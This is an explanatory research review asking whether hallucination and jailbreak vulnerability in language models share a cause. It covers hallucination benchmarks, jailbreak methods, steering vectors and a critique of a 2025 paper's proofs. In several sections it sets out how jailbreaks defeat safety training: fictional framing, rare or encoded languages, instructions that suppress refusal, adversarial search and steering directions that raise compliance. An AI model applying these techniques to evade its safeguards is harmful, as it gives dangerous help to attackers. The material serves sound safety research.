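# Do hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability in language models share a common cause?

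## What the two failures are, and what a common cause would predict

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have two well-known failures. They state falsehoods with confidence, which researchers call hallucination, and they sometimes give harmful help that their developers trained them to refuse. An input that gets a model to give such help is called a jailbreak. Most research has treated the two failures as separate problems, with separate tests and remedies. Since 2025, however, several papers have argued that both have the same cause. *From Hallucinations to Jailbreaks* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), for example, proposes that a single optimisation process underlies both.

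If hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability share a cause, a developer who makes a model more truthful should also find it harder to jailbreak. If their causes are separate, the same work may leave the model as easy to jailbreak as before, or even easier.

### Hallucination

A model hallucinates when it makes a plausible statement that is false or that its sources do not support. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example. They asked three popular chatbots what the letters PGGB stand for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no chatbot replied that it did not know.

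Researchers often classify hallucinations by what they contradict. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts the training data or the outside world, as the PGGB answers do. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the user's input. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the intrinsic kind, in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered two or three every time.

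Researchers still disagree about what counts as hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, separates hallucination from low factuality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the argument for this separation: judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, whereas detecting hallucination requires only checking a response against the evidence the model should have used. On that narrower definition, a model that repeats an error from a document has made a factual mistake without hallucinating. A remedy can therefore improve the score on one benchmark and have no effect on another that defines hallucination differently.

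The usual measuring instrument is a set of factual questions with known answers. SimpleQA, which Kalai and colleagues used, has 4,326 of them. A grader sorts each reply into correct answers, errors and abstentions, and the hallucination rate is most simply the share of errors among all questions. Some benchmarks use the same name for a different fraction. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions on 42 topics to a range of models and divided the wrong answers by all the replies that were not fully correct:

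hallucination rate = wrong / (partly correct + wrong + not attempted)

GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of these questions correctly. Its hallucination rate was 81% by this formula, but that works out to false answers on about 49% of all the questions.

### Jailbreaking

Most chat models will decline to write a letter to someone's employer that makes false accusations against that person. If a user presents the same request as part of a story and the model writes the letter, the fictional framing is the jailbreak. Attackers also translate requests into languages that are rare in the training data, use persuasion techniques, or run an automated search for text that makes the model less likely to refuse.

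Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, break a jailbreak test into a set of harmful requests, a method that transforms them, and a judge. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another language model. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the judge scores the model's output as unsafe or compliant.

That rate depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with probability p, the probability of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p fixed at 1%, ninety attempts give a probability of about 60%.

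The measured success rate depends even more on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three models that anyone can download. Attacks through rare languages had a 96.0% success rate under keyword matching, which counts every response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The rate was 2.7% under a language-model judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. The researchers read 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. One automatic judge is also not always stricter than another. For an attack based on fiction, the success rate was zero under a fine-tuned classifier and 37.3% under the language-model judge. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure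 them validly, and many published comparisons don't meet both conditions.

### Two reasons to decline

A model can decline a request because answering would be harmful, or because it has no sound basis for an answer. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, call the first kind "safety refusal" and use "abstention" for cases where the model lacks knowledge or evidence, or where the question rests on a false premise. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) applies "abstention" to safety cases as well. "Withholding" covers both kinds when the reason does not matter.

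A model should normally abstain when asked for the birthday of an obscure private person, and it should refuse on safety grounds when asked for the letter of false accusations. If it invents a date or writes the letter, it gives an answer it should have withheld. This similarity is much of the reason a common cause is appealing. The proposed cause is usually called over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even when the answer would be untrue or unsafe.

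At best, over-compliance explains only the hallucinations that come from guessing. When a model miscounts the Ds in a word, the whole word is in its input, so the mistake looks more like a processing failure than too much willingness to answer.

### Directions, steering and probes

Much of the evidence on a common cause comes from inside models. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers. These numbers are the model's activations, and a list of several thousand of them defines a point in a space with as many dimensions. If prompts with some property tend to fall in one region of that space and prompts without it in another, then the line from one region to the other tracks the property. Researchers call it a direction and usually compute it as a difference of averages:

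direction = (average activation on prompts with the property) − (average activation on prompts without it)

Lim and colleagues obtain a safety-refusal direction by subtracting the average for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. For abstention, they subtract the average for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones in each of three datasets, then extract the component the three results have most in common. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite.

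Steering uses a direction to change behaviour without retraining. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations at a chosen layer:

new activation = old activation + α × direction

A positive α pushes the model towards the property, and a negative α pushes it away. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that one direction largely controls safety refusal in this way, and later studies compare other directions with it. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as whether a question is answerable, from the activations. It does not change the model's behaviour.

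A successful probe shows that the activations carry some information, which the model may or may not use. Successful steering shows that pushing the activations along a direction changes what the model does, but not that the model's ordinary failures arise from movement along that direction.

### Four possible relations

Suppose a remedy for hallucination also lowers the success rate of jailbreak attacks. A common cause would explain the result, because a remedy that weakened one factor behind both failures, such as over-compliance, would reduce both.

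The two failures could also have separate causes but share a pathway. If a smoke detector and a burglar alarm ring the same bell, cutting the wire to the bell silences both, but a broken smoke detector doesn't stop the burglar alarm from working. Similarly, a language model might detect missing knowledge and harm separately, but rely on one component to turn either signal into a refusal.

A link can also arise from scoring. A useless model that declined every request would have hallucination and attack success rates of zero. Anything that makes a model decline more requests of all kinds improves both scores, whether or not the model gets better at judging when to decline. Errors by the judge can also create a link, since keyword matching counts garbled or invented text as harmful compliance. A judge that counted only accurate content could even make the correlation negative. Nguyen and colleagues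 point to earlier work on apparent jailbreaks with unreliable content. A model with better knowledge would produce fewer of those and more that are accurate, and so dangerous.

Finally, the failures may be independent, and the joint fall may be chance or a general disturbance of the model.

| Relation | What should happen to jailbreak success when hallucination falls | What would count against it |
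|---|---|---|
| Common cause | It falls if the remedy weakens the shared factor, and stays the same if the remedy works by another route | A remedy weakens the supposed factor, yet only one failure changes or the two move in opposite directions |
| Shared pathway, separate causes | It may fall or rise if the remedy alters the shared component, and stays the same if the remedy alters only the cause of hallucination | No change to the supposed component affects both failures |
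| Link made by scoring | It falls under one scoring method and not under another, although the responses are the same | The link survives a change of judge and a separate count of needless refusals |
| Independence | It changes no more than it does after a random intervention | Joint changes recur that random interventions do not reproduce |

Of the four, only a common cause predicts that the two failures will move in the same direction whenever the shared factor changes. With a shared pathway, they could also move in opposite directions. For example, a remedy might make a model more likely to supply correct detail and, through the same component, less likely to refuse a harmful request.

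A dissociation is a case in which one failure changes and the other does not, or in which the two change in opposite directions. A single dissociation need not refute a common cause, because a remedy can reduce hallucination without affecting the proposed cause. To interpret a dissociation, we need to know which part of hallucination the remedy changed.

### A simple decomposition

For questions of fact, a guess requires two things: the model lacks the answer, and it replies regardless.

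hallucination rate = P(model does not know) × P(it answers anyway)

The second probability refers only to questions whose answers the model does not know. The two factors have different origins. Kalai and colleagues show that gaps in the training data set a minimum error rate for a model after initial training. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Whether a finished model answers anyway depends more on incentives. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for an abstention, so guessing a birthday at random, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than abstaining. Neither account involves harmful requests, so a theory of a common cause has to explain how they are connected to these two factors.

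Published scores show that two models can be nearly equal on one factor and far apart on the other. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports SimpleQA results for two small models. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. If we count every question without a correct answer as one the model did not know, the decomposition gives 0.76 × 0.99 = 0.75 for o4-mini and 0.78 × 0.33 = 0.26 for gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model knew slightly less, and its lower hallucination rate came entirely from abstention. *KGHaluBench* (2026) reports a similar difference between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. Each gave acceptable descriptions of 38.80% of the entities, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained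 far more often.

One can also measure the second factor alone by holding the first fixed. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models by asking them to classify 200 invented microbe names, with "NA" as a permitted reply. Because these species do not exist, P(model does not know) is 1 and the hallucination rate equals the tendency to answer. That rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% across the models. Larger models were not always better, since gpt-5-nano did slightly better than the full gpt-5.

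Among current models, too, the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate. In the October 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is again calculated only over replies that were not correct, so it roughly tracks the second factor.

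Compliance with a jailbreak has a different structure. The model may fail to recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm and help anyway. If it withholds only when it has recognised harm, then:

jailbreak compliance = 1 − P(it recognises harm) × P(it then withholds)

If a model hasn't learned the answers to 40% of a set of questions but answers 80% of those anyway, its hallucination rate is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Further training on the facts could halve the share of questions whose answers it hasn't learned, which would lower the rate to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Training it to abstain could lower the rate by the same amount, to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, by halving how often it answers those questions.

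The effect on jailbreaks should differ. Suppose the same model recognises harm in 90% of attacks and withholds help in half of those cases, so that compliance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Better factual knowledge would not change this figure. But if a general tendency to answer contributes to both failures, training the model to abstain should also halve its willingness to help with requests it recognises as harmful. It would then withhold help in 75% of those cases, and compliance would fall to 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.325. If abstention and safety refusal depend on separate tendencies, compliance would stay at 0.55 after either kind of training. An experiment to distinguish these possibilities should therefore change the model's abstention without changing its knowledge. Even a fully shared tendency could not bring compliance below 0.1 in this example, because the model does not recognise the harm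 in the other 10% of attacks.

This illustration uses invented numbers and simplifies in several places. Knowledge is not all or nothing. *CalibraRL* (2026) notes that a single wrong response does not always mean the knowledge is missing, since models sometimes fail to express what they have learned. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, and models sometimes abstain when they know the answer. The factors may also affect one another. A language model that learns more about the world, or about a rare language, may get better at recognising a disguised harmful request. Jailbreaks and hallucination would then both fall without any change in the model's tendency to answer.

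### Why overlap inside a model is weak evidence

Several studies have found that the direction for one behaviour partly overlaps with the direction for another. This overlap does not by itself show a common cause, because it also occurs between behaviours that nobody would attribute to one cause.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, steered six models along directions for traits with no explicit tie to refusal, including openness, self-awareness and certain political attitudes. Depending on the trait, the attack success rate rose by as much as 57 percentage points or fell by as much as 50. The trait's meaning was a poor predictor of the effect. For example, steering towards coordination with other AI systems made the models harder to jailbreak. The steering direction's cosine similarity with the refusal direction was a much better predictor,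 accounting for at least 85% of the variation in the effect in five of the six models under one family of attack. *SteeringSafety*, a benchmark of steering methods, found that hallucination steering also shifted models' political views, by up to 21% to the right in one case and 19% to the left in another. That side effect is not good evidence that hallucination and political opinion share a cause.

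The overlap has real effects. When Li and colleagues removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vector's influence on the attack success rate typically shrank by 15% to 25%. But an effect that can be removed separately is a poor candidate for a common cause. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) describes a method that learns which component of a steering vector damages safety and removes it while preserving most of the vector's intended use. Lim and colleagues found that steering against abstention also weakened safety refusal, but they write that this coupling does not imply a single mechanism.

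### What a good test needs

The first control is a random or unrelated intervention of equal strength, which is needed because almost any disturbance can damage safety training. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that steering in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 2% and 27%. If steering in a truthfulness direction raises jailbreak success by ten points and a random vector of the same length does as much, the increase is not evidence of an effect specific to truthfulness. Lim and colleagues scale their random vector to match the real one for this reason, but they draw only one per model, so the spread among random vectors is unknown. In a training experiment, the equivalent control is the same amount of training on unrelated data.

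A test also needs to count refusals of harmless requests, to catch a model that has simply started declining more requests of every kind. Li and colleagues included this count and found that their vector for hostility to LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate but also sharply raised the rate at which models refused harmless requests. For hallucination, the matching check is accuracy or the number of questions the model declines. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions, which avoids false answers but makes the model less useful. Garbled output needs its own category, because a model that produces nonsense after steering is neither refusing nor helping. Lim and colleagues include such responses in the total but never count them as broken refusals.

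Finally, researchers have to measure both failures in the same model, before and after the same intervention. If one method reduces hallucination in one model and a similar method reduces jailbreaks in another, researchers cannot tell from those results whether the two failures change together. They must also keep the judge and the number of attempts the same throughout, because changing either can affect the attack success rate more than most remedies do.

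## Theories that trace both failures to one source

The easiest way to unite hallucination and jailbreaking is to define one as a form of the other. In *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, a survey of attacks and defences, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) call jailbreaking "a structural hallucination". They reason that some bad outputs are inevitable because training data are never complete, language is ambiguous and models do not reliably retrieve what they have learned. This explains why models give wrong answers, but not why a model would give a correct answer that its developers had trained it to withhold. Later, Chen and colleagues distinguish the two failures on the grounds that a model hallucinates without any malicious input, whereas an attacker causes a jailbreak on purpose.

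Jin and colleagues propose a mechanism that would cause both hallucination and jailbreak vulnerability, and they try to prove mathematically that it exists.

### Two losses and two propositions

Jin and colleagues describe each failure with a loss, a number that an optimisation procedure tries to make as small as possible. For jailbreaks, the loss depends on how probable the model finds some harmful output that the attacker wants:

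jailbreak loss = −log p(target output | input)

If the model gives the target output a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 99% it is 0.01. Attackers with access to a model's internals already search for changes to the input that reduce this loss.

The hallucination loss concerns attention. When a language model computes an output token, it combines information from every position in its input. Attention weights, which add up to 1, determine how much each position contributes. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model hallucinates when too much of this weight falls on irrelevant positions. Their loss singles out one target position, t. For a single output token it is:

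hallucination loss = −log(attention on t) + λ × (sum of the logs of attention on all other positions)

The first term falls as attention to t increases, and the second term, weighted by λ, falls as attention to everything else decreases.

Under the first of their two propositions, the losses approach the same value as the model becomes more focused. A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, before converting the scores into probabilities. The logits of all non-target tokens must shrink towards 0 relative to the target token's logit, and attention on all positions other than t must shrink towards 0 relative to attention on t. The proposition also requires λ to go to 0 faster than the logits do.

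The second proposition is about gradients, the directions in which a small change to the input raises each loss fastest. Jin and colleagues find a term common to both gradients and argue that when λ is large, the two gradients point in similar directions. A change to the input that affects one failure would then tend to affect the other.

### Problems with the proof

The proof of the first proposition assumes its conclusion. Jin and colleagues subtract one loss from the other, set the difference to zero, and solve for the attention weights that would make this true. They then observe that these weights shrink to 0 if λ shrinks fast enough, and conclude that the losses converge. But the calculation only shows what the weights would have to be if the losses were equal, and nothing makes a real model's weights follow that formula.

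The algebra also gathers several leftover terms, including one for the size of the vocabulary, into a constant that it then treats as a normalising factor. These terms do not vanish in the limit, as a small example shows. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the target token has a logit of 2, and every other logit has shrunk to 0. The target's probability is then:

p = e² / (e² + 49,999) ≈ 0.00015

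The jailbreak loss is −log p, or about 8.82. Attention has concentrated on t, so the first term of the hallucination loss tends to 0. The second term also tends to 0 if λ vanishes quickly enough. If λ vanishes more slowly, the second term is negative, because the log of any number below 1 is negative. The hallucination loss therefore ends at 0 or below and cannot approach 8.82.

The model in this example is not confident at all, although Jin and colleagues present their assumptions as describing a highly confident one. If the 49,999 other tokens have logits of 0, the target token needs a logit of about 10.8 to reach a probability of 50%. Ratios between logits are also a poor measure of confidence, because adding the same number to every logit changes the ratios but not the probabilities.

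The proposition would be correct if it assumed that the target's logit grows without limit, because the jailbreak loss would then tend to 0 too. But 0 is the lowest value that −log p can take, so the same loss would tend to 0 for any other target under the same assumption, including the true answer to a harmless question. The corrected proposition would therefore show no special connection between jailbreaks and hallucination.

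The two propositions also require incompatible values of λ. In the first, λ goes to 0, so attention on the other positions drops out of the loss, while in the second, λ is much larger than 1, so those positions dominate it. Even if both propositions were true, they would describe different hallucination losses.

A more basic problem is that neither version refers to truth. Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and t is the position of "France". A model that concentrates its attention there has a low hallucination loss and will probably answer "Paris". Misplaced attention may well contribute to some false answers, but this loss does not separate false answers from true ones.

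The shared term in the second proposition comes from differentiating through an attention layer, so it appears in the gradient of any loss that depends on the layer's output, including the loss for "Paris". In the appendix, the jailbreak gradient includes a factor for the content that each position contributes, and the hallucination gradient does not, so the two share less than the proposition states. Gradients that share terms also need not point in similar directions. For example, if a and b are vectors of equal length, a + b and a − b are at right angles.

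### The gradient test

Jin and colleagues tested the propositions on LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which accept both images and text. They disabled image input to isolate the text side, then used 50 commonsense reasoning prompts and ran 80 optimisation steps on each loss. For the jailbreak loss, they used a gradient-based search for adversarial text.

Both losses fell steadily, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a sign of a shared process, but a loss normally falls when an optimiser is used to reduce it. They add that such a result would suggest that one process can reduce both vulnerabilities. However, a lower jailbreak loss means the attack is closer to succeeding.

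The reported cosine similarities between the two gradients were all above 0.93, whether λ was 0.1, 1, 10 or 100. These are very high, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would usually have a cosine similarity near 0.

But the two gradients, unlike random directions, came from the same model and prompts and passed through the same layers. Testing whether the similarity is specific to hallucination and jailbreaks would require comparing them with the gradient of an unrelated loss, such as the loss for a correct and harmless answer. Jin and colleagues did not include one. If that gradient also had a similarity of 0.93, the result would reflect how gradients behave in these models in general.

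The effect of λ gives some reason to suspect this. According to the second proposition, the gradients align because λ is large. In MiniGPT-4, their cosine similarity was 0.968 when λ was 100, but already 0.934 when λ was 0.1. Most of the alignment was therefore present at a λ too small for the proposition to apply, so something else must have produced it. The test also included no check on whether any answer was true, so it could not show that the hallucination loss tracks hallucination.

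The two failures could still have a common cause. Jin and colleagues also tested hallucination remedies on jailbreaks and jailbreak remedies on hallucination, and those results could be valid even though the theory behind them doesn't hold.

### A bound with the failures at opposite ends

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, also connect hallucination and vulnerability to attack through a single formula, but they place the two at opposite extremes. The formula resembles Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics:

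Δm × Δp ≥ ½

Both quantities describe the inputs that are hard for a model. Roughly, Δm is the width of the band of inputs near the model's decision boundary, and Δp measures how strongly small changes to those inputs affect the loss. If one becomes very small, the other must grow.

Image classifiers are the clearest case. Training a classifier to be accurate narrows the band and makes the classifier more sensitive, so a change too small for a person to notice can make it mislabel a picture. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models hallucinate for the opposite reason. A prompt may constrain the answer so weakly that many continuations fit about equally well, and the product of the two quantities is then far above ½.

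This unifies the two failures only weakly. A lower bound can explain why a quantity stops falling, but it explains little about cases far above the bound, where Zhang and colleagues place hallucination. The inequality also follows from general mathematics that applies to any sufficiently smooth loss, so the theory's empirical claim is that its quantities track real failures.

There is some evidence that they do for images. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers while masking the parts of each image that contributed most to the link between input and gradient. With masking, the accuracy of one classifier, ResNet-18, under a standard attack rose from 0.01% to 77.55%, but an attack with a different objective still reduced accuracy to 1.28%.

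The evidence on hallucination comes from one model with 7 billion parameters and 500 undergraduate mathematics problems. Before the model answered, Zhang and colleagues measured how closely the prompt was linked to its own gradient, and treated a weak link as a warning of hallucination. A panel of five language models then judged the answers. When a hallucinated answer was paired at random with a sound one, the hallucinated answer had the higher warning score about 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simpler score, based on how strongly the model preferred some tokens to others, reached 68.5%. The result fits the theory, but it gives little reason to prefer the theory's score to ordinary measures of confidence.

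Zhang and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, and it is unclear how much their work on images applies to jailbreaks. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt point out in *Jailbroken* (2023) that attacks on classifiers cause errors, whereas jailbreaks draw out dangerous abilities the model already has. The theory may be relevant to attacks that search automatically for small, disruptive changes to a prompt, but it does not obviously explain why a fictional setting or a rare language would work as a jailbreak.

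The theory also implies the opposite of Jin and colleagues' theory. Zhang and colleagues warn that language models may become as fragile as image classifiers if developers suppress hallucination by tying each prompt tightly to one answer. A common cause should make both failures rise or fall together, so this would be a trade-off. The trade-off might not appear soon, though. If current language models are far above the bound, developers can reduce hallucination before sensitivity has to rise.

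### Why models hallucinate without an attacker

The leading explanation of hallucination comes from Kalai and colleagues. They show that a model that would do badly at deciding whether a given statement is valid, which is an easier task than writing, must also generate errors. Their explanation does not involve attention or attacks.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are false. To turn a language model into a test-taker, we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Suppose the model wrongly accepts 30% of the false statements. Each of them has a probability above 1/E, so together they make up more than 30% of what the model generates. But false statements are only half of the test, so these mistakes affect just 15% of it. The rate of generated errors is therefore at least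 twice the rate of mistakes on the test, apart from two corrections:

generated errors ≥ 2 × test mistakes − (valid answers / possible errors) − δ

The corrections allow for the other kind of mistake, in which the model rejects a valid statement. Both are usually small. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and at most two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the first correction is about half a percentage point. The second, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data at the 1/E threshold. Initial training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could lower its loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

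If nothing in the training data indicates a person's birthday, the model can't distinguish the right date from the wrong ones, and the bound guarantees errors. This extends *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which proved a similar bound for a simpler setting without prompts. The same reasoning also covers models that are poorly suited to a task. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spells out the word and counts them correctly.

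The bound applies to models that have only had their initial training. Kalai and colleagues note that it would be easy to build a system that never hallucinates, by having it answer a fixed list of questions and say "I don't know" to everything else. They argue that finished models still hallucinate largely because of how benchmarks grade answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

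The same theorem does little to explain jailbreaks. Kalai and colleagues let "error" mean any chosen set of outputs, so harmful answers can be counted as errors. But the theorem is informative because it shows that a model will produce errors even if its training text contains none, and training text does contain harmful instructions. A model can learn to repeat them by imitating its data correctly, much as it learns to repeat true facts. An explanation of jailbreaks has to show why later safety training fails to suppress these instructions.

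### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues gave the standard explanation of why jailbreaks work in 2023. They propose two causes. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and an attacker can write a prompt that sets the first two goals against the third. The second is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may be able to follow a request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

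Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, then leading models. They used 32 harmful requests from the developers' own safety testing and sorted the responses by hand. One attack added instructions that conflicted with the usual ways of refusing. GPT-4 then complied with 25% of the requests, but with none when the researchers reversed those instructions. This supports the competing objectives explanation, since the pressure to follow instructions favored compliance or refusal depending on what the instructions said.

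Encoded requests illustrate mismatched generalisation. GPT-4 complied with 34% of them, while the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%. The smaller model gave an unclear response in 91% of cases, mostly because it could not read the request, so its lower compliance was not due to greater caution. Here greater ability made the model easier to jailbreak, even though it often reduces hallucination.

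For each of the 32 requests, at least one of 28 attacks succeeded against GPT-4, and at least one succeeded against Claude. The researchers did not grade the answers for accuracy, but they say the harmful ones often seemed informative and correct.

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this account as a prominent hypothesis and says that researchers still do not understand well enough why safeguards fail under some attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for mismatched generalisation, using attacks that combine techniques the model resists when each is used alone.

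Wei and colleagues also ran a small experiment. Developers had trained the models not to invent personal details about themselves, such as a human life story, so a model that did so would be both breaking a rule and hallucinating. The researchers wrote two prompts that asked for such details. GPT-4 declined both in their plain form, but 18 of 29 ways of altering them got it to comply with at least one. Attacks that get a model to break a rule against harm can evidently also get it to break a rule against making things up. This is slight evidence, because it rests on only two prompts and concerns a case in which the developers had trained the model to refuse rather than invent an answer. There may be no such rule against other hallucinations, such as guessing a stranger's birthday.

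### What the separate explanations have in common

Both explanations involve training that rewards answering. Kalai and colleagues point to tests on which guessing scores better than abstaining. Wei and colleagues note that developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions, which makes it harder for a model to refuse when an attacker hides a harmful request among them. A model trained under both pressures might answer by default.

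However, the two pressures have different targets, and removing one does not obviously remove the other. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises a model's score on average only when the model is more than 90% sure.

If someone asks this model for dangerous instructions and it is 95% sure that it knows the correct ones, its expected score for answering is 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, compared with 0 for abstaining. The rule was designed to stop guessing on questions of fact, but here it would favour giving the harmful answer. Rewarding honesty about uncertainty therefore provides no direct reason to refuse harmful requests.

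The explanations also share a mostly superficial similarity in how they treat unfamiliar inputs. Kalai and colleagues list prompts unlike the training data among the sources of error. In mismatched generalisation, the model can understand and answer an unfamiliar prompt, but its safety training does not extend to it. In a hallucination, the ability to answer correctly often fails. A model that coped better with unfamiliar text might therefore make fewer factual errors but also understand more of the requests that users disguise, as GPT-4 did with encoded ones.

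### The case for over-compliance

The strongest version of the common-cause claim is that one general tendency to satisfy requests leads models to guess in one setting and to give harmful help in another. This claim does not depend on Jin and colleagues' mathematics. *H-Neurons* (2025) proposes that a small set of neurons associated with hallucination encodes this tendency, and predicts that changing their activity should also affect compliance with jailbreaks. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026), which re-examined the neurons on factual questions, describes *H-Neurons* as proposing a single signal behind hallucination, jailbreaks and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong.

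This hypothesis fits the incentives that Kalai's and Wei's teams had already identified separately, since both could strengthen a habit of answering. Those incentives need not have created the habit, because *H-Neurons* traces the neurons to initial training rather than to the later training that shapes a model's behaviour. The hypothesis also makes predictions beyond factual guesses and jailbreaks. A model with a strong tendency to comply should accept false premises in questions, follow misleading documents and back down when a user wrongly corrects it. *H-Neurons* tests these behaviours alongside jailbreaks. Such tests matter because the hypothesis would be circular if the only evidence of over-compliance were that a model guesses and gives harmful help. With a separate measure of over-compliance, researchers could check whether models that have more of it also hallucinate more and are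 easier to jailbreak.

At most, over-compliance explains guesses that the model could have avoided by abstaining, and attacks in which it detects the harm but helps anyway. Even in these cases, the tendency to comply may not be general. In Wei and colleagues' tests, Claude v1.3 resisted role-play attacks almost completely, and it also refused a harmless control request with the same role-play framing. Other attacks got it to comply with every harmful request on the list, so the role-play results alone would understate its tendency to comply. Its developers seem to have taught it to refuse role-play prompts, with limited effect on how it responds to other prompts.

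Abstention could be equally specific. A model might learn to say "I don't know" when asked about obscure birthdays without becoming less willing to satisfy other requests.

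## Trying the remedy for one failure on the other

Jin and colleagues tested the common-cause claim on the 7-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They tried two hallucination remedies on jailbreaks and two jailbreak defences on hallucination, and all four improved both the hallucination and jailbreak scores.

### The four remedies

The hallucination remedies change how a model chooses its next word. *OPERA* (2023) modifies beam search, in which a model develops several continuations at once and keeps those with the best scores. The method lowers the score of a continuation that relies too heavily on a few earlier tokens, a pattern that often accompanies hallucination. If the pattern persists, the method returns to an earlier point in the text and chooses again.

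The other remedy, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), runs the model twice, once on the real image and once on a copy blurred with noise. It then combines the two scores for each possible next token:

new score = (1 + α) × score with clear image − α × score with noisy image

Suppose a picture shows a dog on a beach, and α is 1. The word "frisbee" scores 3.0 with the clear image and 3.5 with the noisy one, because frisbees often appear with dogs. VCD lowers its score to 2.5. "Sand" scores 2.8 and 1.0, so its score rises to 4.6. VCD also rules out any token that is much less probable than the model's most probable token. Jin and colleagues describe both methods as reallocating attention, but VCD only adjusts the final scores, so its success would not specifically support their theory about attention.

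The jailbreak defences are prompts. Goal Prioritization tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, gives three worked examples, and asks it to write down its thoughts before its final response. According to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025), AdaShield-Static tells the model to inspect both the image and the instruction, refuse with a standard reply if it finds harmful content, and answer otherwise.

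### The exchange

Jin and colleagues tested for hallucination with 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) and *AutoHallusion* (2024). *HallusionBench* consists of yes-or-no questions about images such as optical illusions, charts and maps, many of which were edited to change the correct answer. *AutoHallusion* automatically inserts unexpected objects into scenes or removes expected ones, then generates questions about which objects are present and where they are.

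For jailbreaks, Jin and colleagues used two kinds of image-based attack. One puts the harmful request into the image as typeset text, and the other combines text and image. The paper takes its harmful requests from "SafeBench", but its citation points to a platform for testing self-driving cars. Jin and colleagues almost certainly used another SafeBench, a set of 500 items released by the creators of the typeset-text attack. Every attack success rate they report is a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, as it would be with 500 items. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists that set among safety benchmarks.

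The table gives their results for HallusionBench and the typeset-text attack.

| Remedy | LLaVA-1.5, correct answers | LLaVA-1.5, attack success | MiniGPT-4, correct answers | MiniGPT-4, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 82.2% | 15.2% | 74.8% |
| OPERA | 42.8% | 34.8% | 41.2% | 27.4% |
| VCD | 35.6% | 30.6% | 33.2% | 25.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | 32.4% | 36.4% | 30.4% | 28.6% |
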